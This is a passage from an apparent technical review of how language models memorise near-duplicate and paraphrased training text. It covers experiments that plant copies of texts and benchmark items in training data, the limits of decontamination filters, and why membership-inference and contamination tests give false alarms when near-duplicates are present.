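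Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the majority result differed from the original fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B it barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.1 percent. Their conclusion that stricter checking leaves the findings intact is true of the weaker models, but the stricter check removed a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in the two GPT-4.1 models.

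## What models retain when near-duplicates are placed in their training data

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a benchmark question was in a model's training data, but a researcher who trains the model herself can choose what goes into the data. Suppose she writes 200 sentences like the one about the Harlow bridge and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. If the model later predicts the included sentences better than the others by more than chance allows, their inclusion must be the reason, because the coin tosses left no other systematic difference between the groups. She also knows how many copies she included, how much they differed from the original and when in training they appeared.

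Placing near-duplicates in a model's training data gives stronger evidence about memorisation than any other design. However, researchers have to pay for the training, so the models are usually small. The results show what planted copies can do to a model, but not what any commercial model has seen.

The design can also fail if the planted and held-out items share wording. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a language test called ELLie when they trained *HUBBLE*, a set of language models with planted text. Many ELLie items begin with the same sentence, and the random draw put some of them in the training data and kept others out. Models trained without planted text got almost none of the items right, while models trained with it got more than half right, even among the held-out items, because they had seen near-duplicates.

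### Measuring an altered copy in exact copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) extended their earlier experiment with artificial sequences in books. They wanted to know how much a near-duplicate adds to a model's memory of the original, compared with another exact copy.

The researchers used Llama 2 7B to generate 200 reference texts of 100 tokens each and randomly chose half of them to plant. For each planted text, they made nine near-duplicates by replacing R randomly chosen tokens, at different places in each copy, with words that the masked model RoBERTa predicted as likely there. They scattered the original and its nine near-duplicates through one of 100 books from Project Gutenberg. The books were added to Project Gutenberg after the release of their main model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, so the model had probably not seen them. They then trained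 the model further on all the books, 8.8 million tokens in total, in a single pass.

For the membership test, they again compared the model's loss with that of a reference model (Llama 2 7B). Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.964. One exact copy and nine copies with 10 tokens replaced gave 0.923.

That looks like a tiny difference, but the AUC can't go above 1, and near the top even several extra copies hardly raise it. To get a usable scale, they trained the model again with one exact copy of each text, then two, and so on up to ten, and recorded the AUC each time. In one run, the near-duplicates with 10 tokens replaced gave the AUC that 6.36 exact copies would have given, by interpolation between six and seven. One of the 6.36 is the original, which was always in the data, so the nine near-duplicates did the work of 5.36 exact copies. The exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, is the share for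 each near-duplicate. If n copies, one of them exact, have the same effect as ν exact copies, then

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1} = \frac{6.36 - 1}{10 - 1} \approx 0.60$$

A ρ of 1 means that a near-duplicate adds as much as an exact copy, and 0 means that it adds nothing. Averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B were:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
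| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results. Across the four models, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 with a tenth of the tokens replaced and 0.13 to 0.19 with half replaced. Two near-duplicates with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore add more to memorization than one exact copy. Near-duplicates can also make a membership test flag a text whose exact form was never in the training data. The values of ρ hardly changed with other membership tests, other learning rates, or reference texts that were close to gibberish.

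Inserting tokens lowered ρ less than replacing them did. ρ was 0.83 with one random token after every 20 original ones, and 0.70 with ten. When Shilov and colleagues scattered the same 20-token pieces separately through the books, ρ was only 0.48, so the model must have linked the pieces across the gaps. They suspect that the model learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they did not test this.

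Changing the order lowered ρ more. Rearranging pieces of the text until a tenth of all token pairs were in reverse order cut ρ to about 0.53. Further shuffling lowered it less than one might expect. With half the pairs reversed, ρ was 0.44 when 10-token pieces stayed intact and 0.31 when the pieces were scattered separately.

A high AUC doesn't mean that the model can recite the text. After ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete only 4 of the 100 planted texts word for word when given the first half. Near-duplicates did make its completions more similar to the originals, though.

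### Shared words and shared meaning

The replacement words in the table's near-duplicates fit their context. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ fell from 0.65 to 0.54 when Shilov and colleagues used random words instead. Replacing 15 tokens with fitting words lowered ρ slightly more, to 0.52. They conclude that the model mostly remembers shared tokens and that shared meaning adds little.

This comparison is a weak test of meaning, because a fitting word can still reverse the sense ("open" for "shut"). Paraphrases are a better test. GPT-Neo was trained on one original and nine paraphrases of each text, from three different models:

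| Paraphrasing model | ρ | Four-token runs shared with the original, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29 |

The more wording a paraphrase shared with the original, the more it contributed. Even GPT-4o's paraphrases (ρ = 0.34) contributed less than copies with 15 random words (ρ = 0.43), which often made no sense but kept more of the original tokens. Overlap may not explain everything, because copies with 25 random words shared slightly more four-token runs with the original than GPT-4o's paraphrases did (33 against 29), yet had a lower ρ (0.29). Meaning might account for that small difference, but so might how the shared words are distributed.

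If memorization depends mostly on matching tokens, a copy of the Harlow sentence with the wrong year should strengthen a model's memory of the original wording about as much as a copy that replaces "closed" with "shut", except for the date. A paraphrase with the right year should strengthen it much less.

### What the filters leave in

Developers try to remove repeated text (deduplication) and test items (decontamination) from training data. Most of their filters look for identical runs of text, so they can easily miss near-duplicates.

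SlimPajama is a public training set of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already discarded half of the original data by removing documents very similar to others. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages, each 100 tokens long, that still appeared word for word about 1,000 times each. They searched 5 percent of the data for near-duplicates and scaled up the counts. On average, a passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within an edit distance of 14 tokens and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which repeat one template with different names and figures, and others from software licences with small differences in formatting.

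These passages are not typical, because the researchers chose them for being repeated so often. But such passages are not rare, since SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 that occur at least 1,000 times.

Researchers also strengthened memory by planting real near-duplicates. At 21 to 30 edits, ρ was 0.67, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for 20 to 25 random replacements. This may be because real edits tend to cluster in a name or a date and leave long stretches intact. In a separate test, cutting tokens from one end of a text weakened memory less than removing the same number throughout.

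With a ρ of at least 0.6, the 4,000 closest near-duplicates would have the same effect as at least 2,400 exact copies, so Shilov and colleagues think they probably outweigh the 1,000 exact copies actually in the data. This assumes that the effects of near-duplicates keep adding up. The experiments measured ρ with nine near-duplicates, and nobody has checked whether it holds for thousands.

A common filter removes any run of 50 tokens that appears more than once. A copy of a 100-token passage can pass this filter with only two tokens changed. If the 34th and 67th tokens differ, no shared run is longer than 33 tokens, and the copy still has a ρ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Shilov and colleagues estimate that about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each passage would survive this filter. Matching shorter runs would catch more of them but also delete more useful text.

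Semantic duplicates are even harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data (the raw text for a model's initial training) and all of its later training data. They used embeddings to find the closest matches to each test problem and a language model to judge whether the matches were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different stories but needed the same algorithm.

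The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they had found:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching 50-character strings | 6.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| GPT-3: matching runs of 13 words | 6.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8 percent | 0.04 percent |
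| All tested methods together | 10.9 percent | 0.6 percent |

The rates are low partly because Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, so the search could find only what they had missed. Filters would probably catch a larger share in raw data, but none of these methods is designed to recognise the same problem in different words. Of the nine model releases whose methods Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed, only Gemini 2.5's mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

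The researchers call their duplicate counts lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample as duplicates. With a hundred matches per problem, even a small error rate can produce at least one false duplicate for almost every problem. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors.

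### Paraphrases planted in pretraining

Shilov and colleagues trained an already pretrained model on their texts, whereas Wei and colleagues included theirs in the pretraining data, among 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in pairs, one on ordinary data and the other on the same data plus book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller training set.

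Exact wording affected the models here too. The researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and added one sentence from each pair to the training data. After as few as four copies, the models began to give the added sentence a higher probability than its paraphrase.

Two further models were each trained on 100 billion tokens in which paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini replaced the exact copies of MMLU questions and invented biographies. Every copy was worded differently, so a biography meant to appear 64 times appeared in 64 versions.

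The models could still recover personal facts. In the easiest format, the researchers gave the model a whole biography with one fact missing and checked which of several candidates it assigned the highest probability. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 100 percent when trained on exact copies and 89 percent when trained on paraphrases. Given only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-copy model when the number of copies was high. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger memory for meaning. However, the smaller paraphrase model could not produce the facts in its own answers.

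The paraphrasing method probably helped. A program rejected any version that did not contain every fact as an exact string, so a birthplace such as "Phoenix, Arizona" stayed the same while the sentence around it changed. The tokens the model would later need therefore appeared in many different contexts, so the result fits well with the idea that memory is built on shared tokens.

After training on paraphrases of MMLU questions, both models answered the original multiple-choice questions no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the models could not generalise from the paraphrases to the originals. But the ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens scored only 28.0 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and a model this weak at the test is a poor subject for the experiment. The same design trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9 percent,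 but the researchers did not plant paraphrases at that scale.

The WinoGrande results are better evidence that models remember planted test items only narrowly. In WinoGrande, a model chooses between two words to complete a sentence, and each sentence has a twin with a small change that reverses the answer. Models that had seen one sentence in training did worse on its twin than on sentences with no planted twin. They also did worse when a question they had seen in one format appeared in another. The models had apparently memorized the exact text and applied it where it no longer fit.

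### Semantic duplicates planted in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, often tasks paired with good answers. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied a worked solution for each training item.

One benchmark was the murder mysteries from MuSR, each based on a tree of facts that points to the culprit. For the semantic duplicates, a program wrote a new story from the same tree or changed branches that did not affect the solution. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about who owns what, and its duplicates in this table are paraphrases. For MBPP, the researchers reworded the exercises and wrote new Python solutions.

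| Percent correct | Before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: copied half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries raised Olmo's score by 22 points, both on that half and on the half with no duplicates in the training data. Remembering the culprit in a particular story can't explain the gain on the second half, so the model must have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. Olmo's score on another set of detective stories stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the gain doesn't transfer, because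 the score was only slightly above chance to begin with. The gain on MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, where the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrases made little difference. When the researchers also shuffled the clues and changed the categories, accuracy fell to about 28 percent on both halves. About half of ZebraLogic's test items were already in Olmo's training data word for word, so many items in the "other half" were not new to the model.

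To test whether similar text is enough without duplicates, the researchers also fine-tuned Olmo on the non-duplicates with the closest embeddings. MuSR scores barely changed. However, the training data contained nothing resembling MuSR, so even the closest texts were not murder mysteries of this kind. A fairer control would use new mysteries built from unrelated trees, with solutions written by the same model. If those also raised the score by 22 points, the duplicates would have provided only practice in solving such mysteries.

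The other experiment used a more realistic dose. About 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of matches to an MBPP exercise were semantic duplicates, which comes to 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models got these percentages right on the 125 mysteries without duplicates:

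| | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models, though part of Olmo's gain comes from a decline in the comparison model, which had scored 57.4 percent after five passes. The duplication rate is also realistic only for a single item. The researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training data. They also took the rate from beginners' programming exercises, which are far more common than stories like these.

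### Why the studies seem to disagree

Paraphrases added little to memory in the first study, preserved facts but not test answers in the second, and raised test scores a great deal in the third. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Shilov and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Further training on books | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
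| Planted share of the data | About 1 percent | 0.08 percent | 5 percent in the realistic test |
| Worked solutions | No | No | Yes |
| Measure | Loss on the original wording | Recall of facts, test accuracy | Test accuracy |

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure memory. Loss on the original wording depends on how well a model predicts those exact tokens, so a paraphrase could teach a model everything in a passage and still barely lower that loss. Shilov and colleagues' finding that memory depends mainly on shared tokens therefore applies to memory for wording. It doesn't rule out that models learn facts or methods from paraphrases.

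Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, provide direct evidence that the two kinds of memory can come apart. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in several styles, such as news reports and blog posts. They then trained models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and asked multiple-choice questions about the events. Training on bare lists of the facts led to the fastest memorisation of the text but the smallest improvement on the questions. Varied documents worked better. (There were fewer lists, so the models saw each one more often, which may explain part of the difference.)

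Accuracy also rose on questions about events the researchers had left out of training, though by slightly less. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not separate knowledge of the facts from familiarity with the style of the material. The equal gains on both halves of MuSR pose much the same problem.

Wei and colleagues showed in their own experiment that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace in a larger training set. A rough comparison across studies suggests how large this effect can be. With a membership test based on plain loss, Shilov and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 from ten exact copies among 8.8 million tokens. For a model of similar size trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues got 0.55 from 16 copies of a book passage and 0.73 from 64.

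The stage of training probably also mattered, but this is an inference. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model showed no memory of them. Planting them only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than spreading them throughout. The other two studies tested their models right after training on the planted material, so the effects they found might shrink if training continued on other data.

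The worked solutions may be the main reason MuSR scores rose and MMLU scores did not. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo reached 86 to 87 percent on MuSR with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 81 to 83 percent with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, so the quality of the solutions matters. They did not test duplicates without solutions. The kind of question probably matters too. Murder mysteries built in the same way can share a method, while learning to answer an MMLU question about anatomy helps little with one about law.

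No study has varied these factors one at a time. A good experiment would start with a model that can already answer MMLU questions and add paraphrases of them early or late in further training, with and without worked solutions. Measuring loss on the original wording, recall of the facts and test score in every condition would show which of these explanations are right.

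## Testing a finished model for memorised wording

The planting experiments depend on knowing what text the model was trained on. For a commercial model whose training data are unknown, testers use four other procedures, which need different kinds of access.

| Procedure | Sign of memorised wording | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy on original and paraphrased questions | More right answers on the originals | Answers only |
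| Compare the loss on a passage with the loss on its variants | Unusually low loss on the original | The model's probability for every token of a text the tester supplies |
| Alter the opening of a passage and let the model continue | The model still continues with the original text | Continuations of raw text, preferably without random sampling |
| Ask the model to pick the original from among paraphrases | It finds the original more often than it does for unseen texts | Answers only |

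Many commercial services return only answers, which rules out the second procedure. This can also spoil the third, because a chat model may comment on an opening instead of continuing it.

### Accuracy on original and reworded questions

The first procedure treats a drop in accuracy on reworded questions as a sign of memorisation. In a typical test, Navarro Carranza used school science questions. Mistral 7B answered 84 percent of the easier ones correctly in their original wording and 74 percent after another model had rewritten them. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, but fewer than changed from right to wrong. He didn't check whether the questions were in the training data. He also left the answer options unchanged, so a model that had memorised them could still have recognised a reworded question.

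A drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions does not by itself show contamination, because ordinary sensitivity to wording can also cause one. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also answer paraphrases correctly after failing the original question, which memory of the original wording can't explain.

The number of repaired answers also helps to estimate how much of a drop needs explaining. If a model has never seen the questions and the paraphrases are as clear as the originals, nothing favours the original wording, so the paraphrases should repair about as many answers as they break. In the earlier example with 500 passages, the variants broke 40 answers and repaired 25. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for 25 of the broken answers, which leaves 15, or 3 percent of the passages. Memorisation might explain those 15, but so might awkward or faulty paraphrases, or chance.

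A small drop in score between the original questions and reworded ones doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated either. Sun and colleagues deliberately contaminated ten models by fine-tuning them on benchmark questions, then counted the questions whose result changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the milder setup, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. This changed 11.8 percent of the results on the original MMLU questions, 11.2 percent on versions with synonyms and 11.7 percent on versions with typos, although the models had not trained on the altered versions. Some of the changes may come from the extra training in general. But if most of them come from the benchmark questions, nearly all of the contamination's effect carried over to the new wording, and comparing scores on the originals and the variants would have missed it.

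Rewording had a larger effect on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and things. The mild contamination changed 29.1 percent of the results on the original questions, 22.7 percent on the versions with synonyms, and 3.4 percent on the versions translated into Chinese. A model can't work out an invented fact from general knowledge, which may be why the wording mattered more.

### Controls for a contamination claim

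New questions of equal difficulty show how much paraphrasing by itself lowers accuracy. Suppose paraphrasing lowers accuracy from 80 to 74 percent on public questions, and from 79 to 75 percent on unpublished questions of the same kind. About 4 of the 6 points lost on the public questions then seem to come from paraphrasing itself, which leaves only 2 for memorisation. Even those 2 are uncertain. If each drop has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example with 500 passages, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

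Fresh questions can mislead if they differ from the old ones in other ways, such as age. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several membership tests on Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the best test had an AUC of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles when the seen and unseen articles came from the same period. The AUC rose to 0.80 when the unseen articles dated from August 2023 or later, more than three years after the seen ones. The newer articles shared fewer seven-word sequences with the training data, so the test was partly detecting their age. New benchmark questions that mention recent events or use newer phrases could cause the same error.

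Another useful control is a model known not to have been trained on the text. If its score drops as much as the suspected model's on the same paraphrases, the drop is not evidence of memorisation. The two models should be about equally strong, since a weaker one may be more sensitive to wording for unrelated reasons.

It is hard to show that a model is clean, though. Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept the 10 that passed three contamination tests on all their benchmarks. One test, Min-K% Prob, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens of a text. Duan and colleagues found that it had an AUC of just 0.52 on the largest model's training data as a whole, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is clean. Publication dates are firmer evidence. RepliQA came out in December 2024, so a model whose training ended before then cannot have seen it.

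The original questions and their variants should also be equally natural. Most originals are written by people, while the variants come from a program, so a model may do better on the originals because they read better. A new benchmark can avoid this if its makers write two versions of every question and toss a coin to decide which to publish. The two sets will then be equally natural apart from chance. If a later model does clearly better on the published set, the likely reason is that it saw those questions in training.

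For an existing benchmark, the tester can calculate a clean model's loss on both wordings and keep only the pairs whose losses are similar. The tester should also paraphrase the fresh questions with the same program, so that any awkwardness it introduces affects both sets.

### Loss on a passage and its variants

Mattern and colleagues introduced the second procedure in 2023 as the neighbourhood attack. The tester makes n slightly altered copies of a passage x, calculates the model's loss L on each, and subtracts their average from the loss on the original:

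$$f(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Suppose the loss on the Harlow sentence is 2.10 and the losses on five variants are 2.45, 2.50, 2.60, 2.70 and 2.75. The variants average 2.60, so the score is 2.10 − 2.60 = −0.50. The more negative the score, the better the model predicts the exact wording compared with the variants, and the more likely the sentence was in its training data.

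Each passage serves as its own control, because the variants of a simple, predictable sentence should have a low loss too.

A negative score proves nothing by itself, however, because random edits raise the loss on almost any fluent text. A writer chooses words that fit together, and a random replacement usually fits worse. Suppose an unseen sentence has 15 tokens and an average loss of 3.00. One of its tokens has a probability of 0.05, which contributes 3.00 to the total. If the tester replaces it with a random token that has a probability of 0.00001, the contribution rises to 11.51, and the average loss rises by

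$$\frac{11.51 - 3.00}{15} \approx 0.57$$

The score for that one variant is −0.57, lower than the Harlow score, even though the model has never seen the sentence. The real effect may be larger, because an odd word also makes the words after it harder to predict. The tester can reduce the problem by using replacements that fit the context, but still needs a cut-off based on similar texts that the model has certainly not seen.

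The choice of tokens to average over can also change the result. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, taught a Qwen model a set of secret codes and then trained it further on other data. In one case, the share of codes the model could reproduce fell from 100 to 88 percent, but the average loss on the first 20 tokens of each text barely changed because the damage was in a token just outside those 20.

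The procedure performs poorly on pretraining data. With the largest Pythia model, Duan and colleagues found AUCs of 0.52 for Wikipedia, 0.50 for medical papers and 0.51 for the whole collection. Only program code did noticeably better, at 0.66. One reason is that such models are trained on most texts only about once, among an enormous number of others, so each text leaves little trace. Another is that unseen texts are rarely completely new. In the unseen medical papers, 41 percent of the seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in the training data. When the researchers used only unseen papers with an overlap of at most 20 percent, the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.74, but such papers are not a representative sample of unseen papers.

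Newer scores include Min-K%++, a 2025 refinement of Min-K% Prob, and EZ-MIA, a 2026 method designed for fine-tuned models. A tester with enough computing power can also use LiRA on a fine-tuned model. LiRA trains many copies of a model, some with the text and some without, and checks which group's scores the suspected model's score resembles. A 2026 experiment, described below, found that all of these methods have trouble with near-duplicates.

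### Continuing from an altered opening

The third procedure gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the real one. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, unless the text is very predictable. Suppose a model that has never seen it could guess each next token with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. It would get 50 in a row right with probability

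$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

At 99 percent per token, which is plausible for a standard licence text or a list of numbers, the probability is 0.61.

A tester can show that a model's continuation comes from memory by altering the opening of the text. Suppose an article begins "The bridge at Harlow opened in May 1907" and continues "Twenty-four years later, in 1931, the council closed it to carts." The tester changes 1907 to 1901. If the model still produces "Twenty-four years later, in 1931", the phrase must come from the original text, because twenty-four years after 1901 is 1925.

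Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied how easily such changes disrupt memorised text. They tested GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, on 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each from its training data. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the other 50 exactly. Only 442 paragraphs, about 3 percent, met this standard, so a model's failure to continue a text is very weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Larger models memorise more, but the same problem applies to them.

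The researchers then replaced one token of each opening at a time with a random token. Sometimes a single replacement was enough to make the model depart from the original text. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, shortened the matching text by 45 tokens. The new continuations were mostly still grammatical and sensible. On average, though, the continuations of memorised paragraphs were harder to change than those of others.

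A later study, *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. The researchers gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each text and measured the share of two-token sequences in the real continuation that appeared in the output. They counted a text as memorised if this share was above one half. When they replaced 30 of the 32 opening tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model's average share fell by 0.6 on memorised texts and by only 0.01 on the rest. They conclude that memorised texts are more vulnerable to such changes.

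That conclusion is doubtful. The score measures agreement with the training text, and the model had not been reproducing the other texts, so their scores had little room to fall. Stoehr and colleagues must have used a different standard for their non-memorised paragraphs, apparently the model's own continuation before the change, since those paragraphs matched the real text for at most 10 tokens. By that standard, a non-memorised text can also show a large change. The two results are therefore compatible. A heavy change to the opening destroys most recitation, while a light change disturbs the model's other continuations more than it disturbs recitation.

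Both studies used only texts from the training data, so neither shows that a model's reaction to an altered opening can separate seen texts from unseen ones. The useful evidence that a model has seen a text is its exact continuation of that text. How easily changes to the opening disrupt that continuation indicates more about how firmly the model has stored the text.

### Picking the original from among paraphrases

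DE-COP, a method from 2024, tests for memorised wording with multiple-choice questions. Each question presents a passage from a book alongside paraphrases of it, and the model has to pick the original. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it is suitable for commercial chat models.

With one original and three paraphrases to choose from, guessing is right 25 percent of the time. A model might beat that rate without having seen the book, for example because a novelist's sentence stands out among three paraphrases by the same program. Suppose a model picks the original for 40 of 100 passages. Guessing would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so 40 is well above chance. But if the model finds the original 35 percent of the time in comparable books it cannot have seen, 40 is only about one standard deviation above the expected score.

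The baseline therefore has to come from books the model has not seen, paraphrased by the same program. Books published after the model's training ended are the obvious choice, but Duan and colleagues' result on newer Wikipedia articles applies here too. New books may differ from old ones in style and subject, which may make their original wording easier or harder for the model to recognise. The tester should also rotate the order of the options, since the position of the original would otherwise affect the score of a model that favours the first option.

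A correct choice also doesn't show which source the model learned the wording from. A famous paragraph may appear in reviews, study guides and collections of quotations, and the model could have learned it from any of them.

### False alarms from near-duplicates

The same difficulty affects tests based on loss, and there it has been measured. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied learners' English, distinguish four situations, which they call worlds:

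| | No near-duplicate in training | Near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|
| Article not in training | Neither | Near-duplicate only |
| Article in training | Article only | Both |

A standard membership test compares "article only" with "neither". The tester sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags, say, 1 percent of articles in the "neither" world. But an article that the model has not seen may belong to the "near-duplicate only" world, and the cut-off guarantees nothing there. If π is the share of unseen articles that have a near-duplicate in the training data, the overall rate of false alarms is

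$$(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{neither}} + \pi\,P_{\text{near-duplicate only}}$$

To measure the second rate, the researchers took 200 articles from CC-News, a collection of online news, that had natural near-duplicates such as syndicated copies. Almost all of these articles shared at least half of their five-token sequences with their closest near-duplicate. Another 100 articles without near-duplicates served as controls. The researchers then did 128 fine-tuning runs on Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and included the near-duplicates in half of them. In every run, they randomly chose whether to include each article itself in the training data.

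LiRA separated seen from unseen articles almost perfectly when the training data contained no near-duplicates. When near-duplicates were present, it flagged 99.7 percent of the unseen articles as seen, at a cut-off meant to flag 1 percent of them. It also flagged practically all the articles that were in training, so a positive result did not indicate whether the article itself had been in training. At these rates, if only one unseen article in ten had a near-duplicate in training, the overall false-alarm rate would be nearly 11 percent.

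Other scores failed as well. At a cut-off meant to flag 5 percent of unseen articles, the false alarms were:

| Score | What was in the training data | Unseen articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Natural near-duplicates | 99.7 percent |
| Plain loss, two separate experiments | Natural near-duplicates | 88 and 98 percent |
| Min-K% Prob | Natural near-duplicates | 97 percent |
| Min-K%++ | Natural near-duplicates | 82 percent |
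| EZ-MIA | Natural near-duplicates | 63 percent |
| Comparison with variants | Natural near-duplicates | 58 percent |
| Plain loss | Semantic paraphrases only | 10 percent |
| Plain loss | No near-duplicates (control articles) | 1.2 percent |

The comparison with variants did better than the rest but was still wrong more than half the time. Training on a near-duplicate lowers the loss on the article, because the two share so much wording. The loss on the tester's new paraphrases falls less, so the gap widens just as it would if the model had trained on the article itself. Liu and colleagues used eight full paraphrases of each article as variants. Variants with only a few changed words would share more wording with the near-duplicates and might reduce the false alarms further.

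But when near-duplicates were present, the comparison was worse than plain loss at detecting whether the article itself was in training, with an AUC of 0.58 rather than 0.90.

For the row with semantic paraphrases, the researchers replaced the natural near-duplicates with rewritten versions that kept the facts but shared almost no five-word sequences with the article. False alarms fell to 10 percent, twice the intended rate. This fits the finding from the planting experiments that memory for wording depends mainly on shared tokens. That finding may not hold after heavier training. After GPT-2 had made several passes over another set of news texts, its plain loss on an original article could be used to detect whether paraphrases of that article had been in the training data, with an AUC of 0.89.

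Removing every near-duplicate family with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retraining the model did not solve the problem. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, plain loss still flagged 92 to 99 percent of the unseen articles with less similar near-duplicates. The effect was also present but much weaker, at 37 percent, with a Qwen model and a lighter form of fine-tuning. With GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, false alarms rose from 1.4 to 81 percent at a nominal rate of 1 percent.

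The exact article does leave some trace in a language model beyond what its near-duplicates leave. When the team set LiRA's cut-off using models that had also trained on the near-duplicates, LiRA caught 64 percent of the articles in the training data and wrongly flagged 2 percent of those that were not. This requires the tester to know which near-duplicates were in the training data, and few testers could find every copy of a news story on the web. For articles with eight near-duplicates, a tester who knew of only one would get a false-alarm rate of 70 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Knowing two reduced the rate to 19 percent, and knowing four reduced it to 6 percent.

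Setting the cut-off for the worst case doesn't help much either. With plain loss, this reduced false alarms to 5 percent, but the test detected only 17 percent of the seen articles that had near-duplicates in training and none of the seen articles without near-duplicates.

These error rates come from models fine-tuned on a small collection shortly before the test, so they should not be used as estimates for a large commercial model. Single texts seen in pretraining leave much weaker traces, as the near-random results on Pythia show. But the experiment establishes that a test can pass every check on clean comparison texts and still be wrong about nearly every article that has a near-duplicate in the training data.

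### Why altered training texts can look unseen

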